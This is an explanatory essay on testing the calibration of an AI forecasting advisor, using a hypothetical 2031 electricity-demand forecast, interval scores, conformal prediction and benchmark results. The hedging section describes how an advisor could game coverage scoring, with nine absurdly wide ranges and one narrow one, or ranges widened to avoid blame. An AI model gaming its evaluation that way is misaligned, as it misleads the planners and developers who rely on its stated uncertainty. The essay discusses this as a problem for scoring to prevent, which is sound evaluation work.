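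The word "likely" causes a problem here because it means a probability of at least 66%. An advisor that gives its range an 80% chance may correctly call it "likely", but scoring it as a 66% range penalises the extra width. The advisor should therefore record an exact probability for scoring, even if its statement says "likely". Bracher and colleagues also describe a weighted version of the score that combines several ranges and a central estimate. In the United States, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked forecasters for 11 ranges, from 10% to 98%. Using several ranges would also test the extremes, which matter most to someone trying to avoid blackouts.

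Anyone scoring the forecast also has to allow for the growth scenario. If data centres add 6 GW instead of 3, a peak of 56 GW doesn't show that the advisor misjudged demand. The advisor can prevent an argument about this by publishing beforehand how the range shifts with data centre growth, for example by 1 GW for each extra gigawatt.

### Testing many forecasts

To check the advisor's calibration, its developer needs a large set of questions and must fix the scoring rules and store the forecasts before anyone knows the answers. For each likelihood term, the developer then compares how often the advisor was right with the term's minimum probability.

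The number of outcomes needed depends on the size of the fault. Suppose the developer wants about an 80% chance of detecting that "90%" ranges are too narrow, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if they are correct:

| True coverage | Outcomes needed | Call the ranges too narrow if | False alarms | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25 | 6 or more miss | 3% | 81% |
| 85% | 300 | 40 or more miss | 4% | 81% |

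A few months of forecasts can therefore expose severe overconfidence, but detecting a gap of five percentage points takes twelve times as many outcomes.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten, such as ten regions in the same winter, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. They then provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent questions. Bracher and colleagues note that statisticians have no widely accepted way to extend the most common test for comparing two forecasters to this kind of dependence.

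Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, ran a similar test without the likelihood words. They asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and let them search a fixed collection of earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 the worst, 61.5%. With 1,000 questions the margin of error is about three points, so all the models were clearly overconfident. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. Stating the required probability helped, with GPT-5.4's coverage rising from 68% when the prompt gave no level to 75% when it asked for 90%. Newer models may do better, but these questions settled within about a year, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts five years ahead.

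The developer should also split the results by confidence level. "Likely" ranges should contain the outcome at least 66% of the time, whatever their confidence. But the advisor has less basis for its low-confidence ranges, so their coverage may vary more between subjects. If low-confidence ranges are as reliable as high-confidence ones in every subject, the labels may not be useful. Distinguishing 80% coverage from 65% takes about 140 outcomes in each group. A quicker check is to give the advisor new evidence after six months and see whether its high-confidence ranges move less than its low-confidence ones.

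The developer can also test the 2031 forecast immediately, without waiting for outcomes, by rewording the questions. The advisor should give nearly the same probability however a question is worded, and its chances of a peak above and below 54 GW should add up to 100%. Counting only changes in the likelihood term would be misleading, because a move from 67% to 65% changes "likely" to "about as likely as not", while a move from 67% to 89% stays within "likely".

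The developer must also separate the effect of wording from random variation. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), models' probabilities had an average standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points when researchers repeated a prompt. When the prompt also explained how the answers would be scored, the typical difference from the original was 12.3 points. If the comparison was between single answers, random variation alone could explain that difference, because two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by 9.7 × √2, or 13.7 points. The new wording did seem to affect the Llama model, whose answers differed by 21.8 points. A developer can separate the two effects by repeating each wording many times and comparing the averages. Because this tests only consistency, an advisor that gives the same wrong answer every time will still pass.

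### Is the widening arbitrary?

The invented example does not show that "likely" is the right word for the models' 90% range, and relabelling would not suit all real models either. If Qin and Andriushchenko had relabelled the 90% ranges in their test as "likely", the label would have been correct but too cautious for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would have been wrong for DeepSeek v3.2, whose coverage was below the 66% that "likely" requires. Assuming normally distributed errors, Gemini's ranges needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's 1.9 times as wide. The IPCC's relabelling corresponds to widening the range by a factor of up to 1.7.

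The developer can instead fit the widening to past errors. One method, conformal prediction, measures how far each past outcome fell outside its range, counting the distance as negative if the outcome fell inside. Suppose the advisor has made 99 similar forecasts. To get 90% coverage, the developer sorts the 99 distances from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that distance is 2 GW, every new range becomes 2 GW wider on each side, so 46–54 GW becomes 44–56 GW. The advisor can then call the range "very likely". The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, however the errors are distributed, provided that the new questions are like the old ones.

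*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on small models making rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer about 60% of the time, whether the researchers asked for 90%, 95% or 99% ranges. After they fitted the correction on held-out questions, coverage on the test questions rose almost to the stated levels. For 90% ranges, the average interval score improved by about 25%, even though the corrected ranges were wider.

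Evidence from energy forecasting is closer to the 2031 question. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) examined the US government's projections of 18 quantities, including electricity sales. The range between the lowest and highest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. The government had attached no probabilities to these scenarios, but a planner who treated them as limits would usually have been wrong. A normal distribution based on the size of past errors was more accurate for nearly all the quantities. Shifting the central forecast to correct past bias usually made it worse, which suggests that an advisor should use past errors to widen its range but be wary of using them to shift its central forecast.

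This approach is limited by the small number of long forecasts. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 years of projections, which contain only six separate five-year periods. With six independent errors, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. The energy system also changes, so errors from a period of flat demand may be a poor guide to errors when data centres are growing fast. The developer still has to judge how much to widen the range for changes not in the record, but can start from a measured error instead of a fixed rule.

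### Would advisors hedge to avoid blame?

A company that sells an AI advisor might prefer very wide ranges, because customers complain about misses. Scoring only on coverage would encourage this. An advisor could even reach exactly 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one very narrow one.

The interval score discourages both. If the true standard deviation is 4.2 GW, a range of 40 to 60 GW almost never misses, but its expected score is 20.1, compared with 12.5 for 46 to 54 GW. The score can also change which model looks best. Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better interval score, because its ranges were more informative. They calculated the score from logarithms so that questions with large numbers would not dominate the average. This works only for quantities that are always positive, so it can't be used for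 a change in emissions, which could be negative.

It is useful to compare the AI advisor's interval score with that of a range built around last year's value and the size of past changes. An advisor that scores worse than this simple method adds little. In Kaack and colleagues' test, repeating the latest value gave a better central forecast than the government's for 10 of the 18 quantities.

The score doesn't reflect what an error costs the user. Suppose a shortage costs the region nine times as much per gigawatt as spare capacity. The region should then build enough capacity that demand has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it, which is about 55.4 GW if the standard deviation is 4.2 GW. The top of the "likely" range, 54 GW, is too low. The score also won't influence a company that worries more about lawsuits than accuracy, unless customers or regulators see the results and act on them.

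### What if the answer comes too late?

The 2031 peak will be known in about five years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the models. The outcome of a question about 2050 will come too late to improve the advisor.

The advisor can add forecasts of intermediate indicators, such as peak demand in 2027 and 2028 or the number of data centres that apply for a grid connection. These should rest on the same assumptions as the main forecast, so that a failure exposes a fault in the reasoning. If grid applications in 2027 are double the forecast, the government can ask for a new estimate without waiting until 2031. The developer should score each lead time separately because, as Bracher and colleagues point out, scores for longer forecasts tend to vary more and can dominate an overall average.

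Good early results may give false reassurance. Suppose the advisor's forecast of annual growth is typically wrong by 1 GW. If the errors are independent from year to year, the typical error in total growth over five years is √5 GW, or about 2.2 GW. If the advisor makes the same mistake every year, the error is 5 GW. It takes several years of results to begin to tell these cases apart. Intermediate indicators also can't test for a change that has not started, such as a new technology that reduces data centres' power needs after 2029.
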